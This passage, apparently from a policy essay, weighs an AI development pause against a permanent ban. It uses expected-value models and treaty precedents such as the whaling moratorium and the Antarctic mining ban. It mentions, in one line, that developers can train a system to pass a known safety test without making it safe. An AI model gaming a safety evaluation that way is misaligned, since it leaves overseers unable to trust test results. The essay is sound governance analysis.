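| −1,000 | Imperfect test, h = 0.2, k = 0.1 | −230 | −27.9 − c | −30 | 0 |

In the last row, an informed choice is worth only 3 because the test passes too many unsafe systems. The pause's advantage over a ban that is equally likely to be violated shrinks from 49 to about 2, so the ban would rank higher if delay reduced the pause's value by more than that.

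### Choosing between a pause and a ban

A pause is better than a ban if

(1 − h − k)I > (b − k)W + c

The left side is the value of being able to build later, after allowing for the chance that nobody gets to make that choice. The right side is the extra harm from breaches under the pause, plus the loss from delay. If breaches are equally likely under the pause and the ban, the first term on the right is zero, and the pause is better whenever the left side is greater than the loss from delay.

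The argument for a permanent ban is therefore strongest if people would respect a ban more than a pause. They might, since companies that expect a pause to end have a reason to keep their engineers and chips ready. If the loss is 1,000, the test is perfect and delay does no harm, a pause with less than a 15% chance of a breach is better than a ban that nobody breaches. If the ban has a 10% chance of a breach, the limit for the pause rises to 23%. With the imperfect test, the limit is under 1% when nobody breaches the ban and about 11% when the ban has a 10% chance of a breach, so the pause would have to be almost as secure as the ban.

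The size of the loss also affects whether entrenchment or breach matters more. If an unsafe system is worth −100, each extra percentage point of risk lowers the value of the pause by 0.7 for entrenchment and 0.5 for breach. If an unsafe system is worth −1,000, the reduction is still 0.7 for entrenchment but rises to 3.7 for breach. A government that expected the larger loss should therefore accept up to five more points of entrenchment risk to reduce the risk of breach by one point.

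### A ban that someone might repeal

Few bans are permanent in the sense the formula requires. If a later government would repeal a ban after a system passed the test, the ban is a pause with a high chance of entrenchment.

Let r be the chance of a repeal. The ban is then worth rI + bW − c, which is the formula for a pause with h equal to 1 − b − r. With a loss of 1,000, the perfect test and a 10% chance of breach, a ban with no chance of repeal is worth −30. If delay costs nothing, each 10-percentage-point increase in r adds 7. The ban is worth −16 if r is 20%. If r is 70%, it is worth 19, the same as the original pause.

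Whether a law or treaty is called a ban or a pause therefore matters less than the chance that someone will lift it at the right time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that resembles a ban but is formally a pause. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing used in each training run, track AI chips and outlaw dangerous research until AI could be developed safely.

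A planned end date should make entrenchment less likely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a course in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But an end date does not protect against breaches, and in Gan's model of such agreements, a secret project that starts later catches up faster.

### How likely a bad outcome has to be

The 30% chance of an unsafe system is only an illustration. The table below gives the range of chances for which a pause is the best of the three courses, if the test is perfect, delay does no harm and nobody would breach the ban. A breach is still 20 points worse than building now when the loss is 100, and 70 points worse when the loss is 1,000.

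| Chances of entrenchment and breach | Unsafe system worth −100 | Unsafe system worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.2, k = 0.1 | 20% to 87% | 3% to 41% |
| h = 0.4, k = 0.1 | 32% to 83% | 5% to 33% |
| h = 0.2, k = 0.2 | 24% to 76% | 4% to 24% |

Below each range, building now is best. The test would rarely stop anyone, so it is not worth the risk of losing the chance to build. Above the range, the ban is best because the test would rarely pass a system, so a pause would mostly add opportunities for a breach.

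*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. At that risk, building now is best in every row of the table if the loss equals the gain, and a pause is best in every row if the loss is ten times the gain. Two people who agree on the risk can therefore support different courses if they disagree about the size of the loss relative to the gain.

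Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain, as Yampolskiy does, would give a probability above every range in the table. But if the ban were as likely to fail as the pause, the pause would still be ahead by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 at a 98% chance of an unsafe system, and almost any loss from delay would cancel that advantage.

### Turning the cost of delay into years

So far, c has been a number of points. To turn it into years, it helps to separate two kinds of cost.

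People who die during a pause miss the benefits of a later launch. They would also have died under a permanent ban, so their deaths lower the value of an informed choice but do not make a permanent pause worse than a ban. In the first row of the main table, lawful later building contributes 49 points to the pause, and the pause is 11 points better than building now. Building now is therefore better if more than about 22% of today's population would die during the pause, because the pause would then lose more than 11 of those 49 points.

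That would take about 10 years at Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses today's rate of about 0.75%, which gives 34 years. The answer for people now alive lies between the two.

Carlsmith also puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If that were the only loss from waiting, the losses would take about 250 years to add up to the 11 points. Carlsmith concludes that continued delay is worthwhile if each year lowers the risk from superintelligence by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count.

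A pause lasting 250 years, or even 34, would probably have a much higher chance of a breach. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would match the leader's AI performance in a little over two years. Progress might be slower under a pause. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce one for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades.

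Other harms occur whether or not the pause ever ends. Bostrom mentions a recession, greater conflict as people lose hope of a richer future, and longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI, which a more advanced system might have reduced. A ban has similar harms, which the simple formula bW leaves out. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a veto on AI development that permanently costs households a fraction of their consumption, because halting progress requires heavy government intervention.

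Suppose that enforcement subtracts 5 points during a pause that ends and 20 points if it continues forever. With the larger loss and the perfect test, a ban that nobody breaches would then be worth −20 instead of 0. The pause has a 20% chance of becoming permanent, so enforcement would lower its expected value by 8 points, to 11.

### How strict the test should be

A stricter safety standard catches more unsafe systems but also rejects more safe ones. Suppose a government replaces the imperfect test with one that passes only 50% of safe systems and 1% of unsafe ones. The value of an informed choice rises from 3 to 32 if an unsafe system is worth −1,000, but falls from 57 to about 35 if an unsafe system is worth −100. In the second case, the pause is worth 26 − c, well below the 40 from building now.

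Carlsmith warns that some supporters of restraint want to lift it only after a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. A system might never meet such a standard, in which case an informed choice would be worth 0 and the pause would amount to a permanent ban. The standard is too strict if rejecting safe systems loses more value than preventing disasters saves.

### Errors in option-value arguments

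Many arguments about pausing AI go wrong because they leave out one of these terms, or include it for only one course.

**Comparing an ideal pause with a real ban.** Carlsmith defines idealised restraint as restraint that works on everyone, that people can start and stop rationally, and that has no side effects beyond the delay. With a loss of 1,000, such a pause would be worth 70, and a ban with a 10% chance of a breach would be worth −30. A pause with realistic faults would be worth 19, which reduces the pause's advantage over the ban from 100 to 49. Supporters of a ban can make the opposite mistake by comparing a pause that governments lift too early with a ban that every government obeys forever.

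A comparison is misleading if it counts breaches against only one course. A pause with a 20% chance of a breach looks worse than a ban that is never breached, which is worth 0, but a ban with the same 20% chance is worth −60. People who favour building now can also forget that their careless rival exists whether or not anyone pauses. The value of 40 for building now assumes that the careful developer finishes first. If a careless rival has a 30% chance of finishing first with a system worth 20, building now is worth only 34.

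The likelihood of a breach also depends on what each side expects the other to do. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, your country has a good reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the danger from 10% to 50%, so both countries may prefer to keep the agreement. Arguments that assume a breach is inevitable can help to cause one by leading each country to expect the other to rush.

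*Pausing AI is positive expected value* compares a 2034 launch of superintelligence that has a 50% chance of success to a 2100 launch that has a 70% chance. It values success at about $10²⁶, failure at −$10¹⁸ and never building superintelligence at $0. The expected value is then $5 × 10²⁵ for the 2034 launch and about $7 × 10²⁵ for the 2100 launch. The post claims that no reasonable choice of numbers would change its conclusion that pausing is better, but its calculation assumes that the 2100 launch will happen. If the pause had more than about a 28% chance of becoming permanent, the earlier launch would have the higher expected value.

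The value of $0 for never building also needs checking, because a low enough value would make building now better than pausing. One reader objected that civilisation might collapse without greater intelligence, and the reply was that a negative number could be used without affecting the conclusion. In the running example, however, if never building were worth −20, the pause in the first row of the main table would be worth about 43 instead of 51, and if it were worth less than about −27, building now would be better. Pausing loses value because some pauses become permanent and some systems fail the test, and in both cases superintelligence is never built.

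One extreme payoff can decide the whole comparison. With the values in *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, building now is better than a permanent ban as long as its chance of success is above one in 100 million. Almost everyone would reject that conclusion, including most people who want a pause. *The standard case for delaying AI* describes a common argument for delay that takes a similar step, treating even a tiny reduction in existential risk as worth far more than faster technological progress. But a pause that becomes permanent might also lose an enormous future, so the value of that future should be counted on both sides of the comparison.

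In the running example, a large enough gain always makes building now better than a pause that has any chance of becoming entrenched. If the loss is large enough instead, the best course is whichever is least likely to end in an unsafe system, which could be the most tightly enforced ban. Someone who enters an astronomical number for either has therefore often settled the answer before considering what people could learn during a pause.

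A comparison is more informative if it reports where the answer changes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* sets the value of safely winning the race at 1 and considers larger and larger losses from an uncontrolled system, to find when a moratorium becomes rational for each country. For a lone developer choosing between building and never building, the paper's 15% risk of catastrophe gives building a negative expected value once the loss is more than about 5.7 times the gain. Readers can then judge whether the loss is larger than that.

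The value of keeping an option open depends on people using it well when they most need it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* criticises the argument that humanity should avoid extinction for now because people could still choose to end civilisation later if the future turned out badly. If it did, the people in charge would probably be unable or unwilling to think carefully about that choice.

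The same problem can affect a pause. When the loss is 1,000, a one in four chance that a government will build every system regardless of the test result lowers the value of the later choice from 70 to −5. The pause would then be worse than a ban with the same chance of failing.

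## Designing a pause that can be lifted or made permanent

A pause can go wrong by becoming permanent, by failing to prevent a breach, or by ending before anyone has good evidence of safety. Most clauses that guard against one of these dangers make another more likely, so drafters have to decide which danger would do more harm.

The table includes the earlier figures for entrenchment and breach and adds premature lifting, in which a government lawfully builds the system regardless of what the test would have found.

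| One more percentage point of | Value lost if an unsafe system is worth −100 | Value lost if it is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Breach | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Premature lifting | 0.3 | 3.0 |

People who expect a moderate loss should want a pause that is easy to lift, while those who expect an enormous loss should want one that is hard to lift, even at some risk that nobody ever lifts it.

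### Sunset dates and high thresholds

A pause with a sunset date ends on that date unless governments renew it, while an open-ended pause continues until they lift it. The difference matters most when governments disagree. If ten governments need a three-quarters majority, or eight votes, to lift or renew a pause, any three of them can keep an open-ended pause in force forever or end a five-year pause by refusing to renew it.

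A sunset date guards against entrenchment because supporters of the pause have to keep winning the argument. But a long pause then has to survive many votes. One that began in 2030 with five-year terms would need five renewals to last until 2060, when Yudkowsky and Soares' enhanced researchers might be at work. If each renewal had a 90% chance of passing, the pause would have only a 59% chance of lasting that long.

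A known end date also encourages breaches, since companies stay ready to restart. A government that expects a race when the pause ends can gain by secretly starting a year early, and it has little to lose if the agreement collapses so close to the end date.

If the threshold for lifting a pause is high, companies have less reason to prepare for a restart, and a government under pressure cannot easily end it. But a minority can keep the pause in force after the evidence has changed.

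By the figures in the table, a sunset date is worth having if the loss is moderate, even if it raises the risk of premature lifting by two points for each point it takes off the risk of entrenchment. If the loss is ten times as large, a sunset date is worth having only if it lowers the risk of entrenchment by more than four points for each point it adds to the risk of premature lifting.

### The whaling moratorium's review

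The International Whaling Commission uses both kinds of default. Under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), commercial catch limits are zero for 1986 "and thereafter", so the moratorium continues if members cannot agree. By contrast, from 2026 Indigenous communities that hunt whales for food can continue without a new agreement. Their catch limits renew automatically every six years, provided that scientists advise that the hunt will not harm the whales, the country concerned does not ask for a change, and the hunt continues as before. Members adopted this rule in 2018 by 58 votes to 7, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental talks.

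An AI pause could combine the two defaults in the same way. Systems that had already passed their tests would remain permitted unless new evidence counted against them, and anything more capable would remain prohibited until governments voted to allow it.

The whaling moratorium's review clause had gaps that drafters of a superintelligence pause could avoid. It required the International Whaling Commission to assess the moratorium's effects by 1990 and "consider modification", so members could comply by considering a change and rejecting it. The clause did not specify which scientific finding would be enough to resume whaling, or what would happen if the commission missed the deadline.

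The International Whaling Commission accepted its scientists' method for setting quotas in 1994, but wanted an inspection scheme before using it. This was reasonable because Soviet fleets had secretly killed far more whales than they reported. But members who opposed all whaling had little reason to agree on a scheme that would allow it to resume. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the commission acknowledged an impasse in 2007.

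The voting rule then protected the moratorium. Members had adopted it in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, one vote more than the required three quarters. Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that in 2006 they voted 33 to 32 that it was "no longer necessary". The convention requires three quarters to lift it, or 49 of those 65 votes, though Herro gives the threshold as two thirds.

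A compromise also failed in 2010. The Taipei Times (2010) reported that Japan, Norway and Iceland, with American support, had offered to reduce their catches over ten years if members lifted the moratorium. Opponents refused, so the ban formally remained in place while whaling continued. At the latest meeting, in Hobart, members withdrew a resolution that could have led to the return of commercial whaling, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

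A stronger review clause would require a published finding by a set date and specify what happens if it is late. For example, the vote needed to lift a pause could fall from three quarters to a simple majority. This would reduce the risk of the pause becoming entrenched, but it would also give those who wanted to lift it a reason to obstruct the review.

### The Antarctic mining ban

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) prohibits all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date. The belief that it expires in 2048 is a common mistake, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antarctic Treaty Members Reaffirm Commitment to Mining Ban* (2016). The ban will be reviewed in 2048 only if a government asks for a review.

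Until 2048, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every state with a vote on Antarctic matters, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). From then on, any of these states can call a review conference, which can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties if that majority includes three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991.

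Adopting an amendment is easier than bringing it into force, which requires ratification by three quarters of the current consultative parties, including all of the original 26. Even if each of the 26 independently had a 97% chance of ratifying a sound amendment, the chance of all 26 ratifying it would be only 45%.

An amendment to the mining ban must also include binding rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms, so governments cannot lift the ban first and work out the regulations later. A similar clause in an AI pause would reduce the risk of premature lifting, because a licensing body would have to exist before development resumed. But it would also increase the risk of entrenchment, because opponents of lifting the pause could keep it in place by refusing to agree on that body.

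The United States insisted in 1991 that the protocol include a way around such a deadlock. If an amendment has not come into force three years after its adoption, any party can give notice and leave two years later. Even if a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, no party could leave this way before 2053. The exit gives governments with a veto a reason to compromise, because blocking carefully regulated mining might lead to unregulated mining. In an AI agreement, the equivalent threat would be a race to superintelligence, which is much more dangerous than unregulated mining.

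The Antarctic mining ban has lasted since 1998, but few companies have had a strong commercial reason to break it. Similar rules might work less well under the commercial pressure that AI would create. Telangana Today's *Shifting geopolitics, climate crisis can impact this final frontier* describes tension at a 2024 meeting after reports that Russia had found large amounts of oil and gas in Antarctica. The ban exempts research, which makes such disputes hard to settle because a rock survey can serve both geologists and oil companies.

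### Rights to leave and to opt out

A right to withdraw makes governments more willing to join a pause and less likely to remain trapped in a mistaken one, but it also gives them a lawful way to restart a race. A member of the whaling convention can leave on 30 June of any year by giving notice by 1 January. A six-month notice period may be too short for AI. In Gan's model, a country that started a secret project two years into a pause would need only 5.7 months to catch up with the leader, so it could start work when it gave notice and catch up by the day it left. A longer notice period would help only if inspections continued until it ended.

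The whaling convention also lets a government opt out of a new rule by objecting within a set period, as Norway did. A similar right would defeat the purpose of an AI pause because, while the harm from Norway's opt-out is limited to the whales its whalers catch, one country's superintelligence could harm everyone.

Withdrawal can also make a pause harder to lift for the members that remain. Japan has had no vote in the whaling commission since it left. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, members backed the moratorium in 2024 by 37 votes to 12. If the governments most eager to resume AI development left a pause, the remaining members would be less likely to lift it, and more of the world's AI development would be outside their control.

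### Conditions and the people who certify them

The 2025 superintelligence statement, which Hardin quotes in full, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions are met. It does not commit anyone to lifting the prohibition afterwards. That may be enough for a campaign statement, but a treaty would need a rule for deciding when the conditions have been met and what happens next.

| | Whaling moratorium | Antarctic mining ban | 2025 statement |
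|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody agrees | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Review | Due by 1990 | On request from 2048 | No date |
| Condition for lifting | Scientific advice, with no set test | Binding rules on mining | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Votes needed to lift | Three quarters of those voting | All voting states until 2048, then the special rules | No rule |
| Leaving | About six months' notice | Two years' notice, after a stalled amendment | No rule |
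| Research | Each government issues its own permits | Exempt | No rule |

If the conditions for lifting a pause are vague, opponents of lifting can always argue that they have not been met, which makes entrenchment more likely. Precise conditions make it more likely that the pause is lifted too early, because developers can train a system to pass a known test without making it safe. Drafters also cannot foresee which tests will matter in ten years, so they could instead settle who updates the tests, how often, and how long before a decision the new versions must be ready.

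Consensus can be a very strict standard. Suppose nine experts judge systems independently, and each approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If all nine have to agree, they will approve only 39% of safe systems. If seven are enough, they will approve 95% of safe systems and about 0.03% of unsafe ones. Real experts would do worse because they would read the same test results and make some of the same mistakes, but a rule that gives every expert a veto would still reject many safe systems.

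Carlsmith thinks certification could work reasonably well within one country. A company would submit its evidence of safety to a regulator that does not itself build AI, as aircraft makers do with the Federal Aviation Administration. Rival countries would find it much harder to agree on a certifier they both trust. Certifiers might need to see the methods behind an American system to judge it, and the United States would expect any Chinese staff to pass those methods on to China. A secret project could then use them, so the process for lifting the pause safely would also make the pause easier to violate.

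Countries could share all their methods openly, but the leader would lose its advantage and secret projects would benefit. They could also pause without a procedure for approving new systems, but that would make the pause much harder to lift. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checking or more neutral certifiers might offer a middle option, but he does not claim to have a solution.

### Building the brakes before stopping

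Governments could prepare for a halt without starting one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, proposes an "Off Switch". The *Summary* of MIRI's report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes this as the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects and check that nobody is continuing in secret. Governments would track advanced chips, restrict the publication of methods that make AI cheaper to build, and steer key researchers towards safer work.

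Setting up the switch could take years, so MIRI wants governments to start even if they disagree about whether to halt. They could use it after a disaster that served as a warning, or earlier, since a warning might never come. MIRI suggests a short pause first, to give countries time to prepare a longer moratorium. It prefers a global halt and offers the switch as a starting point if a halt is not yet politically possible.

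Even an unreliable switch could be valuable. One that stopped half of the unsafe systems in time would raise the value of going ahead from 40 to 55, the same increase as from the even chance of shutdown considered earlier. If an unsafe system is worth −1,000, the same switch would raise the value from −230 to −80, which is still worse than never building. A half-reliable switch could therefore do harm if people went ahead because of it when they would otherwise have stopped.

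Carlsmith calls his version "building the brakes". He wants the ability to slow or stop AI development if stronger evidence shows this is necessary. He doubts that one long pause, followed by a return to unrestricted development, is the best way to use that ability. Developers would instead need permission at each new level of capability, and the standard for granting it could change with circumstances. For example, if an unapproved project were catching up, waiting for more evidence might become more dangerous than continuing.

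MIRI expects the switch to lead to a long halt. Carlsmith has doubts about a halt lasting decades, partly because a new leader might take a country out of the agreement. He also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that in practice people could not enforce such a decision forever.

### The power to say stop and go

One of Carlsmith's main worries is that an effective international pause would concentrate power. A national regulator can stop a company without controlling its AI, but countries have no neutral regulator above them, which could push governments towards a single joint project or let one dominant country decide for everyone. Checking that nobody was improving AI methods in secret would also require much more intrusive surveillance than counting chips.

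MIRI thinks the risk of lasting authoritarian control is relatively low if countries build the Off Switch together, and higher if one country first gains a decisive advantage. Carlsmith is more worried, but he notes that unrestrained development could also concentrate power, and that a pause might give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances.

He suggests safeguards such as dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses. Dividing oversight makes abuse harder, but if each body has a veto, it also makes the pause harder to lift. A sunset clause that covered only the inspectors' emergency powers, and not the halt itself, would let governments reconsider those powers without automatically permitting superintelligence.

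### What a pause has to keep alive

To build a superintelligence after a pause, people would need researchers who understand advanced AI, enough chips to train and test the system, and institutions able to approve it. All of these could also help someone break the pause.

Safety research makes it especially hard to design a pause that is both easy to police and useful for learning. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow to do all the necessary work in a reasonable time, so he wants AI systems to do much of it. A pause would then have to allow access to capable models and large amounts of computing. Banning most work on advanced AI would be easier to police, but people would learn less.

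The whaling convention shows how a research exemption can weaken a ban. Each government issues its own permits for scientific whaling, on whatever terms it chooses. The commission's scientists can comment on a proposed permit but cannot refuse it, and Japan used such permits to continue whaling on a large scale. It would be safer to have a joint body approve AI safety research, although governments would again worry about their secrets.

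Whether to stay ready to restart depends on how bad an unsafe superintelligence would be. Suppose keeping researchers and chips available avoids a slow restart, which makes a safe superintelligence worth 10 points more. With a 70% chance of reaching an informed choice and a 70% chance that the system is safe, this adds about 5 points to the value of the pause. If an unsafe system is worth −100 points, readiness is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a breach of the pause by less than about 10 percentage points. At −1,000 points, the limit is about 1.3 percentage points.

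Drafters could reduce the danger by keeping the chips at declared sites under joint inspection and funding the researchers to work openly on safety. A country can stay ready to resume without breaking the agreement. For many years after the 1963 test ban treaty, the United States kept facilities for resuming nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and it never used them. But inspectors could detect an atmospheric explosion much more easily than they could detect a few researchers improving an algorithm.

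Institutions also need practice in approving AI systems. A body that spent 20 years only catching violations would probably recruit people who were good at that, and would have little experience of approving anything. It could gain that experience by licensing narrow AI for medicine and science, which MIRI would allow during a moratorium. But if it approved too much, developers might combine the permitted systems into something more general.

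### Signs of trouble

A pause may be becoming permanent if good test results change nothing, if a review date passes without a published finding, or if new conditions appear after researchers have met the old ones. Another sign is that governments keep paying inspectors but stop paying for safety tests, because they are then maintaining the halt without preparing to decide whether to end it. The length of a pause is poor evidence, since an honestly run pause would also continue if systems kept failing their tests.

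Governments could also state every year which findings would persuade them to lift the pause. If governments with enough votes to block lifting it could not name any, the pause would already be close to a permanent ban. A change in their reasons for keeping the pause would be another sign of this, as it was with the whaling moratorium.

Signs that a pause is failing include missing chips, refused inspections and a growing list of exemptions for national security. It is also a warning if permitted systems achieve more with the same amount of computing, because a secret project could use the same methods. Limits on computing would then have to become stricter, as Carlsmith suggests.

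When researchers stop publishing, it can be a sign that they are working in secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. If a pause restricted publication, as MIRI proposes, this clue would disappear, because researchers would stop publishing whether or not they were working in secret.

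A clean inspection record is also weak evidence of compliance if inspectors would probably miss a secret project. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a secret project exists and inspectors would have a 32% chance of finding it, as in Gan's model. If they find nothing, the chance that one exists falls only to about 7%. With a 90% detection rate, it would fall to about 1%. Governments could estimate the actual detection rate by hiding a few harmless imitation projects and counting how many the inspectors found.
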